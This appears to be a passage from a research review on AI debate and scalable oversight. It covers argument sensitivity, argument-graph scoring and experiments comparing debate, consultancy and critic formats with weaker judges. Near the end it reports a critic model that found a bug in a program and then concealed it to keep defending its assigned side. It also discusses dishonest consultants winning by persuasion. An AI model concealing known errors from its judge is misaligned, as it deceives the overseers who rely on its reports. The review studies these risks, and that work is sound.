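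### An honest debater who makes a mistake

The guarantee for an honest Alice requires her to answer every sub-claim correctly. Suppose 65 of her 66 papers qualify and she is wrong about the last one. Her conclusion survives the loss of that premise because the majority still stands. But if Bob picks the bad paper, she has to defend a false answer and can lose the debate even though her conclusion is true.

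Alice could avoid this risk by leaving out any paper she doubts, but a sensitivity limit of 4 does not allow this. With 65 favourable papers out of 99, it takes 16 errors to reverse the majority. The sensitivity is therefore 65/16, or about 4.06, which is above the limit, so she loses at once.

The judge could forgive an occasional loss instead. This works well in a debate of one round, where the honest Alice with one bad paper loses 1 run in 66 and a dishonest Alice loses at least 17 in 66, but it works badly over three rounds. Suppose an honest Alice's only mistakes are in the final round, where she is wrong about one favourable answer in every 66. None of these mistakes affects a conclusion further up, and she loses about 1.5% of runs. A dishonest Alice whose arguments all have the same 66-to-33 majority can lose as few as (17/66)^3 of runs, or about 1.7%. The judge would need a very large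 number of runs to tell them apart. In deep debates, the protocol can therefore distinguish lying from perfect honesty much more easily than from honesty with a few mistakes.

### What the judge and the rule have to get right

In the mathematical model, the judge's ruling on a final claim is correct by definition, so repeating the debate cannot remove a bias that affects every ruling.

Random mistakes cause a different problem, because they make honest debaters lose. If the judge is wrong about 1 ruling in 100, an Alice who is right about everything wins all 191 runs only about 15% of the time. The judge would have to compare loss rates instead, which would be about 1% for Alice and could be as low as 2.5% for a liar. Telling these rates apart with 95% confidence on each side takes roughly four times as many runs. Chen and colleagues suggest reducing such errors by rephrasing a question,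 or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Both methods take more human time, and neither removes a bias that everyone shares.

The combining rule matters even more, because it can change the sensitivity without changing any evidence. With 99 true sub-claims, requiring only a majority instead of all of them cuts the sensitivity from 99 to just under 2. A debater who could choose the rule after seeing the evidence would have a reason to choose a lenient one. Li and colleagues therefore fix the rule at the start, and they assume that people can easily tell whether a proposed way of splitting a claim fits the rule. Arguments in ordinary debates rarely come with such a rule, and the debaters may disagree about whether a majority of papers should settle the question.

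### Cheap to audit, but not necessarily true

A rule can also be wrong even if every premise is accurate. Suppose researchers tend to leave trials of a drug unpublished when it shows no effect. A debater arguing that the drug works could accurately cite 66 favourable trials out of 99 published ones. The argument has a sensitivity of only 3.9, and a judge who checked all 99 trials would find nothing wrong with them. The drug might still not work, because the published trials are a biased sample of all the trials.

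High sensitivity does not make an argument doubtful. A mathematical proof with 99 necessary steps has a sensitivity of 99, but if a computer has checked every step, there is little reason to distrust it. By contrast, if a debater invents 99 crashes to show that a program has a bug, the argument has a sensitivity of 1. Every premise is false, but a single check is enough to discover this.

How much a limited number of successful checks should raise a judge's confidence depends on the argument's sensitivity. For the 100-step argument that was either sound or had one false step, ten successful checks raised the judge's probability only from 0.5 to 0.53. If the argument is instead a majority of 66 in 99, and the judge knows that the rule is sound, a false conclusion would pass ten random checks less than 4% of the time. Ten successful checks would then raise the probability from 0.5 to at least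 0.96. Before the checks, the difference in sensitivity gave the judge no reason to prefer either conclusion.

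## Does the structure of support predict which arguments survive in practice?

The removal test and fractional block sensitivity both describe what should happen to a conclusion when a premise fails, but real judges may react differently. Only experiments can show how closely verdicts follow the structure of support, and the existing ones provide indirect evidence.

### What a direct test would need

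A direct test needs debate transcripts with the premises and the links between them marked. It also needs an attack on a single premise, and the judge's verdict and confidence level before and after that attack. Experimenters would use the marked structure to predict how much support each argument should lose, then compare the prediction with the change in the judge's confidence.

A judge may abandon a linked argument simply because the rebuttal was well written. One way to separate structure from content is to put the same premise and the same rebuttal into two different arguments. Suppose the coding debater says a pull request is safe to merge because all the automated tests pass, and the reviewing debater replies that the tests ran on an earlier draft. In one version, the coding debater's second premise is that the tests cover every way the change could fail. That premise is linked to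 the first, because good coverage is no help if the tests ran on different code. In the other version, the second premise is that a senior engineer approved the final draft, which supports merging even without the tests. If judges respond to structure, the rebuttal should reduce their confidence in the argument more in the first version.

Some judges should also read a reply of the same length that attacks nothing relevant, because people may lose confidence just from seeing that someone objected.

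The studies below cover parts of the problem, such as whether models can recover an argument's structure from a transcript and whether scores based on structure match human verdicts. None of them tests whether the structure of support predicts which arguments survive.

### Scoring a debate as a graph

Researchers in computational argumentation, a branch of AI, draw a debate as a graph. Each argument is a point, and an arrow from one argument to another means that the first supports or attacks the second. Every argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which is how credible it is on its own. A rule then raises or lowers this score according to the strength of the argument's supporters and attackers.

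Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, give the formula for one such rule, called DF-QuAD. For a claim with base score b, let S be the product of (1 − strength) over all its supporters, and A the same product over all its attackers. If there are no supporters or no attackers, the corresponding product is 1. Then

strength = b + (1 − b) × (A − S) if A is at least S,

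strength = b − b × (S − A) if A is less than S.

For example, a claim that a pull request contains a bug might have a base score of 0.5 and three supporting crash reports, each with a strength of 0.6. Then A is 1 and S is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.064) = 0.968.

The coding debater now attacks one report with a counter-argument of strength 0.9. The report's strength drops from 0.6 to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.06. S becomes 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.94 = 0.1504, and the claim's strength falls only to 0.925. If the attacked report had been the claim's only support, the claim's strength would have fallen from 0.8 to 0.53. The graph predicts that the same rebuttal will weaken the claim about six times as much when the report stands alone.

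Refuting supporters can never push the claim below its base score, which can represent how often similar pull requests contain a bug.

Yin and colleagues also give each arrow a weight between 0 and 1 for how relevant one argument is to another. A lower weight can then represent an undercut. If the weight of one report's arrow falls from 1 to 0.1, the report counts as 0.06, the same as after the attack on its content. Yin and colleagues calculate how sensitive a claim's strength is to each weight, which in a debate would identify the link most worth attacking. They wanted to let users correct a system's output by adjusting the weights, and they tested the method on artificial graphs that imitate recommender systems and neural networks.

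### Where a plain graph goes wrong

The 0.936 in this calculation is also the probability, worked out earlier, that at least one of three independent crash reports is right. DF-QuAD combines supporters as if they were independent and each supported the claim on its own, so it overrates linked arguments. Suppose the three supporters are premises that support the claim only when taken together. The claim still scores 0.968, because the graph is the same. If the opponent refutes one premise completely, with an attack of strength 1, the argument loses all its force and the score should return to 0.5, but it falls only to 0.92.

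An annotator can fix this by merging linked premises into one point. If the premises are independent and their strengths are treated as probabilities, the merged point has a strength of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 and the claim scores 0.608. An attack of strength 0.9 on any one premise reduces that score to 0.511. But the annotator has to notice that the premises are linked before drawing the graph, because the formula does not detect linked premises.

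Shared premises cause a similar problem. Suppose all three crashes occurred with a particular version of a library, and the coding debater argues, with strength 0.9, that production uses a different version. The predicted damage depends on which part of the argument the annotator marks as attacked.

| How the annotator draws the rebuttal | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|
| No rebuttal | 0.968 |
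| As an attack on one report | 0.925 |
| As an attack on each of the three reports | 0.585 |
| As an attack on the claim itself | 0.518 |

The third row is the best reading, since the rebuttal makes all three reports irrelevant but is not evidence that the code is free of bugs. An annotator could easily choose the second row if the reviewing debater had mentioned the library version in only one report. Adding the library version to the graph as a supporter of all three reports would not solve the problem, because in DF-QuAD a report that loses its supporter returns to its base score of 0.6, when it should fall close to zero.

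Counting a claim's supporters is especially risky when several of them are AI models. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared human essays on 195 *New York Times* debate questions with essays by five models. Among essays that defended the same main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting points were unique, against 9.1% of the models'. Three models that back a claim may therefore be giving the same reason, and a single rebuttal could answer all three. The study measured repetition between essays, so it does not show that one AI debater offers fewer reasons than a person would.

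### Can models recover the structure from a transcript?

In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) used graphs that human annotators had drawn of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men* and of short debates from online collections of pro and con arguments. They gave language models only the arguments, without the arrows but in their original order, and asked the models to rank them from strongest to weakest. They then compared each ranking with the one that QuAD, a close relative of DF-QuAD, produced from the full graph.

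With a simple instruction, the four main models produced rankings that barely matched the formula's. Their average rank correlation with it was 0.11 on both sets of debates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The best method gave the models three solved examples with the reasoning written out, which raised the correlation to 0.46 on the short debates and 0.35 on the play. Length made the task harder, and with that method the correlation fell from 0.43 for the play's third act, which has 11 arguments, to 0.33 for the first, which has 39.

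Sanayei and colleagues also asked the models to reconstruct the arrows between arguments. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are right with the share of real arrows that the model found. The best average was 0.71 on the short debates and 0.59 on the play. At 0.71, a model would get three or four arrows wrong in a typical short debate, which has about twelve. As the crash reports show, misplacing even one attack can change the prediction completely.

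The models also relied on the order of the arguments. When Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the arguments without changing any links, the correlation for one model, Llama 3 70B, fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the short debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The four main models date from 2024, so current systems may do considerably better.

A low correlation can result from an unreasonable formula rather than a poor model. Sanayei and colleagues gave every argument a base score of 0.5, so a claim that cites a large study starts with the same score as a bare assertion. QuAD can also overstate the effect of a weak objection, because when a claim has both supporters and attackers, it scores each side separately and averages the results. If someone adds a nearly worthless objection of strength 0.01 to the claim with three supporters, QuAD cuts the claim's strength from 0.968 to 0.73. DF-QuAD ("discontinuity-free"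 QuAD) cuts it only to 0.963. A model that sensibly ignored the objection would have differed from QuAD. Sanayei and colleagues chose QuAD partly because earlier research had found that its principles match human judgments of argument strength.

One debate used by Sanayei and colleagues could serve as a direct test. The main claim is that random breath tests deter drunk driving, and one of its three supporters cites a 20% fall in alcohol-related crashes. An opponent replies that habitual drunk drivers won't respond to such tests. The QuAD formula gives the main claim a strength of 0.49 with this reply and 0.52 without it, so the reply should hardly affect the main claim. Testing this would require showing judges the debate with and without the reply, but Sanayei and colleagues measured agreement with the formula, not verdicts.

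Human annotators do not fully agree on the structure either. When annotators of these datasets decided whether one argument supports or attacks another, their agreement was 0.74 for the play and 0.70 for the short debates, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deciding whether two premises are linked is probably harder. The problem of shared premises also doesn't arise in these graphs, because each argument supports or attacks at most one other.

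### Do structural scores match human verdicts?

In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using models to rank the arguments in a debate. Five models wrote 7,000 arguments for 300 debates on 50 topics, and six other models acted as judges. When the judges ranked all the arguments in a debate directly, two judges typically put about two thirds of the pairs in the same order. Misra and colleagues then asked each judge only how strongly each argument attacked each of the others, and used a formula to turn the answers into a ranking. Agreement rose to about four fifths of the pairs. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, rose from between 0.31 and 0.34 to about 0.62.

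The formula lowers an argument's score when others attack it and raises the score when others attack its attackers. In a small example, one full-strength attack cuts a claim's score from 1 to 0.5. When a third argument attacks the attacker, the claim recovers to 0.84, even though the third argument is itself under a weak attack. Explaining this idea to the judges and asking them to rank the arguments themselves did not have the same effect. Their agreement rose only to 0.39 when the arguments had been written independently, and fell to 0.06 in turn-by-turn debates.

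Agreement between judges doesn't make a ranking right, since sorting the arguments by word count would produce perfect agreement. The GRASP ranking nearly matches the order from least to most attacked, with a correlation of about −0.96 between an argument's rank and the total attack on it. Such a ranking can favour arguments that are beside the point. In a debate about giving young people's votes more weight, one of the 40 arguments was that secure blockchain platforms could handle weighted votes. The formula put it in the top three for all six judges, but when the same judges ranked the arguments directly, they placed it between 17th and 39th. Misra and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the formula finds structurally central arguments. A simpler explanation is that few arguments contradict this one because it has little bearing on whether the policy is a good idea.

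The experiments also used no support links, so they can't show whether linked arguments fall more easily than convergent ones.

Misra and colleagues compared their scores with human verdicts in 5,717 online debates, where people had voted on which side was more convincing. They predicted that the side whose arguments scored higher would win, and were right 49.3% of the time, no better than a coin toss. In the larger set these debates came from, the side opposing the motion won about 59% of the time, so always picking that side would have worked better.

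Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether structure predicts verdicts, and its result is discouraging. But the evidence is weak, because the graphs may have been poor. An older and much smaller language model scored the attacks by estimating how likely one text was to contradict another, and many good rebuttals, including undercuts, don't contradict anything their target says. Misra and colleagues conclude that structural strength and persuasiveness are different things. That is plausible, but poor graphs would have produced the same result.

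Newer models can identify attacks fairly well. Misra and colleagues tested six of them on 152 pairs of points and counterpoints from a debate website. On average, the models scored the attack from the matching counterpoint at 0.76 and attacks from other arguments on the page at 0.38. But the matching counterpoint had the highest score for only 23% of the points. The models also differed widely in how many attacks they reported. In one debate, some reported at least a slight attack in over 95% of the possible pairs, and others in only 50 to 65%.

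### The opponent chooses the target

GRASP counts only the attacks that somebody made, so an argument that nobody attacked gets the top score. This would be misleading in AI debate, because opponents never attack most premises. To predict which arguments survive, we would also need to know which premise the opponent will attack.

Alshomary, Syed and colleagues (2021), in *Argument Undermining*, tried to predict which premises of an argument are weak, using posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They treated each post's title as the claim and each sentence below it as a premise, and counted a premise as weak if a commenter had quoted it in order to reply. A language model trained on about 26,000 posts then ranked the premises of new posts by weakness. The premise it ranked weakest had been quoted in 50.6% of the new posts, compared with 42.5% for a premise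 chosen at random.

A second model then wrote counter-arguments against the weak premises. To test whether knowing the target helped, Alshomary and colleagues gave this model the sentences that commenters had actually quoted and compared it with a similar model that did not get them. Three annotators judged 50 examples, and the majority preferred the informed model's counter-argument in 28 (56%). If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this high about a quarter of the time, so this is little evidence that targeting the weakest premise makes a counter-argument better. Models of that period also wrote poor arguments whatever their target, and a modern debater might use the information better.

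A quoted premise isn't necessarily false or important, because a commenter may pick it only because it is easy to mock. Alshomary and colleagues also did not measure whether the original claim survived the reply. Their ranking model used only the wording of the claim and its premises, not how the premises supported one another.

Any study of ordinary debates has to account for opponents choosing their targets. A skilled opponent will look for a premise that is vulnerable and necessary. Linked arguments would then lose often, partly because of their structure and partly because the opponent had found a real mistake. But a debater who knows that everything depends on one premise may defend it especially well, which would make linked arguments look safer than they are. People may also give several separate reasons because they have no good one, so convergent arguments could lose often because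 the reasons are weak rather than because of their structure.

Experimenters could avoid these problems by choosing at random which premise to attack. This would show how judges respond to the loss of a premise, but not how arguments fare against an opponent who picks the target. To measure that, they would need a second group of debates, with the same arguments and judges, in which the opponent chooses the premise. The difference between the groups would show how much an argument's survival depends on the opponent's choice.

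## When does a rebuttal help the judge reach the right verdict?

Researchers have more often studied whether an opponent helps judges reach the right verdict than which premises a rebuttal defeats, which is a harder question. Results range from large gains in accuracy to none, and some judges have done worse with an opponent.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

The early experiments mostly used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, because it is easy to show a passage to the debaters and keep it from the judge. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people who had not read the whole passage one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make them more accurate. A follow-up added a round of counter-arguments and found no benefit either.

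Michael and colleagues (2023) ran longer debates in which people who had the passage argued before judges who did not. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters. Judges that were weaker models reached 76% accuracy, compared with 48% when they answered without a debate. Human judges reached 88%, compared with 60%.

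*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where nothing was hidden from the model judges. Debate did better than consultancy in which the consultant was randomly assigned a side. It reliably did better than a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see.

The judge's accuracy may rise because debaters quote passages the judge can't otherwise see. If so, it would rise even if neither side refuted anything.

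### A critic who is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debates in which the judge could see everything except the answer key. The study used 976 programming problems, where a solution is correct if it passes hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid.

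1. The proposer, a stronger model, writes a solution.
2. The critic, the same model in a different role, examines the solution and agrees or disagrees with it, giving reasons.
3. Both make two rounds of speeches. They write at the same time, so neither can answer a speech until the next round.
4. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct.

Neither debater may change sides, but both can win, because a critic who endorses a correct solution is also right. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends the same kind of solution without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than consultancy with a randomly assigned side, because the proposer defends its own answer.

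Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages one F1 score for recognising correct solutions and another for recognising incorrect ones. If three quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 75%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.43 because it never catches an incorrect solution.

Debate helped in three of the five debater-judge pairings. In the last two columns of the table, the first figure is for consultancy and the second for debate.

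| Debater / judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Verdicts endorsing a wrong solution | Correct verdicts where the judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.140 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.140 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.157 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
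| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.014 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.002 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

The last two changes in macro-F1 are indistinguishable from zero, but the experiment could easily have missed gains smaller than about 0.03 for gpt-oss and 0.05 for the smallest judge.

Most of the benefit came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions. This matters in training because approving a wrong solution teaches a model to produce more like it, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

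In the Opus pairing, when the judge, Opus 4.5, saw only the solution, it wrongly rejected correct solutions in 21.0% of all cases and endorsed wrong ones in 16.0%. The proposer's defence cut wrongful rejections to 2.5% but raised wrongful endorsements to 27.7%. When the judge saw the critic's opening assessment instead of that defence, wrongful rejections were 0.8% and wrongful endorsements 19.2%. Here the critic helped mainly by agreeing with correct solutions that the judge would otherwise have rejected, which a critic who always had to object could not have done.

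### What the critic and the judge each need

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. The judge must also check the critic's objections, not simply summarise them as testimony.

The larger Qwen pairing easily meets the first condition. The judge scored 0.661 from the solution alone, while the critic's own assessments work out to about 0.86. When the judge could read what the critic wrote, it scored 0.83 to 0.85. With gpt-oss, the critic scored slightly lower than the unaided judge, and with the smallest judge, the critic scored only 0.007 higher.

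A debater that solves problems better than its judge does not necessarily help the judge. The larger Qwen debater solved 73.7% of the programming problems by itself, and its judge solved 65.2%. The gap was almost the same for gpt-oss (67.7% and 59.0%), but debate helped only the Qwen judge. Every debater was also better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the two whose judges gained nothing from debate.

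A gpt-oss transcript shows what can happen when a judge does not check a rebuttal against the code. The proposer's program should print 1 when its input is zero, but it prints 4. In its last speech, the critic pointed out this input but wrongly said the output was 0. The judge replied with a table in which the program treated zero as a special case and printed 1, but the program contains no such case. The judge dismissed the objection with a stated confidence of 0.99, although tracing three lines of code would have confirmed the bug.

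The evidence for the first condition is stronger, because Elasky and colleagues also tested another judge on the same transcripts. When they replaced the Qwen judge with the larger model that had produced the debates, the judge's score from the solution alone rose from 0.661 to 0.801, and the gain from debate fell from 0.140 to 0.033. The gain shrank because the larger model scored higher without the debate, while the score with the debate hardly changed.

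In the same comparison, the size of the gain from debate depended strongly on the judge's instructions. Under the original prompt, the judge was told to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own check. A simpler prompt raised the smaller judge's consultancy score and barely changed its debate score, so the gain fell to 0.073. Elasky and colleagues treat this as the more robust estimate for the pairing. With the larger judge and the simpler prompt, the gain was only 0.019, which could be due to chance.

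The second condition is harder to establish. Claude Opus classified the judges' behaviour from their written verdicts, and no person checked its labels. Both conditions also failed on the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A judge who copied a more accurate critic would match its accuracy without checking anything, so the first condition alone may explain why those two pairings gained nothing. Checking is still important if the critic may be dishonest, since a judge who copies it provides no independent oversight.

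### Removing the later exchanges

Elasky and colleagues tested how much the speeches contribute by removing both rounds and showing the judge only the solution and the critic's opening assessment. This made no measurable difference to macro-F1 on the three pairings where debate had helped. The judge gave the same verdict with and without the speeches on 94% to 99% of problems. For the larger Qwen pairing, macro-F1 was 0.846 without the speeches and 0.833 with them.

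The judges benefited from one independent critique and gained nothing further from the replies to it. This does not show that attacking an answer is useless, because a critic's opening assessment is already an attack whenever it disagrees. Adding a second consultant did not have the same effect as adding a critic. When two consultants independently wrote and defended their own solutions, the larger Qwen judge's macro-F1 was 0.021 higher than with one consultant, which could be chance, and the smallest judge's was 0.056 lower.

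The shorter format is also much cheaper for labelling answers. Once the solution existed, an opening critique and verdict cost about $0.13 per puzzle with the Gemini models, compared with $0.49 for a full debate.

A judge's average accuracy can stay the same even when many of its verdicts change. The speeches made the smallest judge more lenient toward both correct and incorrect solutions, turning 104 rejections into endorsements and 28 endorsements into rejections. Wrongful rejections fell from 11.4% to 7.5% of cases, but wrongful endorsements rose from 11.1% to 14.9%.

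Replies should matter most when the critic is wrong. Critics objected to correct solutions in 0.8% to 1.7% of puzzles but in 3.0% to 10.7% of programming problems, where a false trace of a program can look convincing. In one case, a critic tracing a correct program left out a line that updated a counter and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated the trace. An exchange like this could lead the judge to accept a correct solution if the judge checked the code, but false objections are so rare that this would hardly affect the average.

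The format also limited what replies could achieve, because both debaters kept discussing the whole solution instead of narrowing the dispute each round. Removing the speeches therefore does not test whether narrowing helps. Elasky and colleagues also did not train any models on the debates, so they could not detect effects on training. A proposer trained against an opponent that questions every step might learn to write clearer solutions, and a critic trained against a proposer that replies might learn to invent fewer faults.

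They also did not test subjective tasks, such as judging a piece of writing or an experimental design. The judge might need more explanation on such tasks, because it cannot settle an objection by tracing a program. Even the conclusion about code and puzzles may not hold for other models, because it comes from only five pairings.

### A bug that the critic found and then denied

Elasky and colleagues illustrate a successful debate with a programming problem about trees. Given two numbers, n and s, a program must connect n points into a tree that branches out from a root. A point's subtree consists of that point and everything that branches from it, and the sizes of all the subtrees must add up to s. If no such tree exists, the program must print "No".

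The smallest possible sum comes from a star graph, where every other point is attached directly to the root. The root's subtree then contains all n points and each of the others contains one, so the sum is

n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1.

The proposer's program rejects only values of s below n. When n and s are both 3, it prints "Yes" and returns a star whose subtree sizes add up to 5.

The judge approved this program when it saw only the solution. It had traced the problem's examples and one trivial case, none of which exposed the error. After the full debate, it rejected the program. It cited the minimum of 2n − 1, tried n = 3 and s = 3, and found that the sum was wrong.

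In their summary, Elasky and colleagues say the critic argues from the star graph, but in the full transcript the critic defends the program throughout. It reports no bugs in its opening assessment. It even traces the case n = 2 and s = 2, where no valid tree exists, and accepts "Yes" as the right output.

The bound first appears in the critic's next speech, in reasoning printed before the speech itself. The critic works out that the minimum is 2n − 1, notes that the program may fail, and considers admitting it. It then cites its instructions to represent its position as correct and decides to keep defending the program. In its next speech, the proposer dismisses "hypothetical boundary inputs" such as n = 2 and s = 2, which suggests that it had seen the critic's reasoning.

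The judge may have taken the bound from this passage, in which case the decisive information came after the opening assessment, contrary to the usual pattern in these experiments. The judge may also have worked out the bound itself. Either way, the opening critique doesn't explain the correct verdict, because it endorsed the program. The transcript is better evidence against forbidding critics to change sides, since that rule gave this critic a reason to conceal a bug it had found.

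A judge who overrules both debaters can also be wrong. On another programming problem, the same judge model rejected a correct program that both debaters had endorsed. Its stated reason was that one line would overwrite the last item in a list, but the line above prevented this.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People often come to a debate with an opinion, which a rebuttal may correct or wrongly overturn. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 121 factual claims about COVID-19. The participants were 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics. In each session, a participant judged a claim, questioned one or two AI advisers over three rounds, and judged it again. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources.

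Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies. Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 71.1% after debate and about 56% after consultancy. Sceptics improved under both formats, reaching 69.0% after debate and 64.3% after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues describe this smaller difference between formats as not statistically significant in their main text, but as significant in the caption of their first figure. The main text is more plausible, given the size of the difference and the number of sessions.

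Debate was especially good at protecting correct opinions. People with mainstream views went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies, where an adviser argues without an opponent. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one, the person kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time.

The size of debate's advantage depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Rahman and colleagues' session counts show that judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the true answer and 37% when it defended the false one. The consultant's side was assigned at random, so accuracy averaged 60%. If judges responded the same way to a consultant who was right more often, consultancy would overtake debate's 70.1% accuracy once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. Debate therefore helps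 protect judges from an unreliable adviser, but it could make people less accurate if it replaced an adviser who was nearly always right.

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on less familiar subjects such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement is that the government banned them, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then lost interest. A general belief that nobody ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft makes the false statement more tempting.

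The human experiments involved 507 people in five conditions. Roughly half of the people began with the correct general belief about their topic. Each person judged one debate or consultancy. In the main debate condition, participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 answers right) to 57.6% (53 of 92) after debate, a statistically significant improvement. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy, a difference well within what chance could produce.

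This is good evidence that the debates helped people revise mistaken answers, but weaker evidence that debate is better than consultancy. The debate group started ten percentage points lower, so it had more room to improve. The final scores differ by about nine points, and groups of this size would differ that much by chance about a quarter of the time. A score of 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing.

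The benefit may extend beyond the statement under debate. In another condition, Carro and colleagues asked judges after the debate about a different statement on the same topic. The judges' accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before the debate, but the difference could be due to chance. Combining several judges' answers and giving more weight to the confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further, which was about 62%.

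Model judges gave mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The other three commercial models showed no clear change.

Carro and colleagues also instructed model judges to start with a general belief that was either true or false. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%. When the judges started with a false belief, Gemini's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told judges both to answer from their assigned perspective and to abandon it for a good enough reason. A judge that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction.

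The paper title's claim that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments is therefore too broad. The comparison with people is also uneven, because most of the commercial models could already answer correctly, while the human group that improved had started below 50%.

### Letting the debaters agree

In the star-graph debate, the critic had to defend an answer it had come to doubt. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format that would let it change its answer. Two models, called consultants, answer a question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the crux, which is the premise, inference or smaller question that causes the disagreement. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The process ends when they agree or after five turns. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

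Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions where one consultant was right and the other wrong. With disagreement resolution, judges' accuracy averaged 62.1% across two pairs of consultants, two weak judges and three sets of questions. In a debate where neither consultant could concede, it averaged 49.2%, about the same as guessing between the two answers. The judges did better than in that debate, at 57.0%, when the consultants argued separately without replying to each other.

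Disagreement resolution may not have helped the judge assess the arguments. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge adopted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The judge's accuracy therefore mostly measures how often the consultants agreed on the correct answer. Compared with always following the stronger consultant's original answer, disagreement resolution was more accurate with one pair of consultants (67.6% to 64.9%) but less accurate with the other (56.5% to 64.4%).

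Selecting only questions where exactly one consultant is right also excludes cases where both start with the same wrong answer, which are the most dangerous for a judge who trusts consensus. Outside an experiment, nobody would know which questions to exclude.

Disagreement resolution assumes that the consultants are honest. Jiang and colleagues argue that a dishonest model would be just as much of a problem in debate. That is doubtful, because in debate the honest side must keep presenting its objection to the judge, whereas in disagreement resolution the dishonest consultant could win by persuading the honest one to concede. But a judge who cannot evaluate the objection may gain little from hearing it, and disagreement resolution did best with the weakest judges. With one pair of consultants, it beat debate by an average of 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judges, but fell behind by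 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger levels of judge.

### Why the results conflict

Hidden information explains some of the disagreement, and it fits Elasky and colleagues' first condition. A debater who has read the passage will usually recognise the right answer more often than a judge who has not. When the judge can see everything, the debater needs some other advantage, such as being better at finding bugs. But knowing more than the judge is not enough. The human judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiments had not read the whole passage and still gained nothing from short arguments.

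General ability is a poor guide to this advantage, which is better measured on the task itself. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is neither too small nor too large. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters to benefit, and the small open models too weak to follow them. Yet GPT-5.2, also a strong judge, did improve. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are successive versions of one model, but Opus 4.5 solved only 28.8% of the puzzles, compared with 60.5% for Opus 4.6. That gap could explain why debate helped so much in this pairing.

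The judge also has to be able to use the arguments. On the questions Jiang and colleagues chose, the consultants knew far more than the judges, who averaged about 20% without help. The judges may have had little basis for choosing between graduate-level arguments because they couldn't check them. This would fit the second condition, but Jiang and colleagues did not measure how much checking their judges did.

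The same debate can look useful or useless depending on the baseline. In some of the tasks that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used, judges did better with debate than with consultancy, where a single AI argues for a randomly assigned side, but no better than when they answered alone. Comparing the judge's verdicts before and after a debate avoids this problem, but it can't show much improvement if the judge already knows most of the answers.

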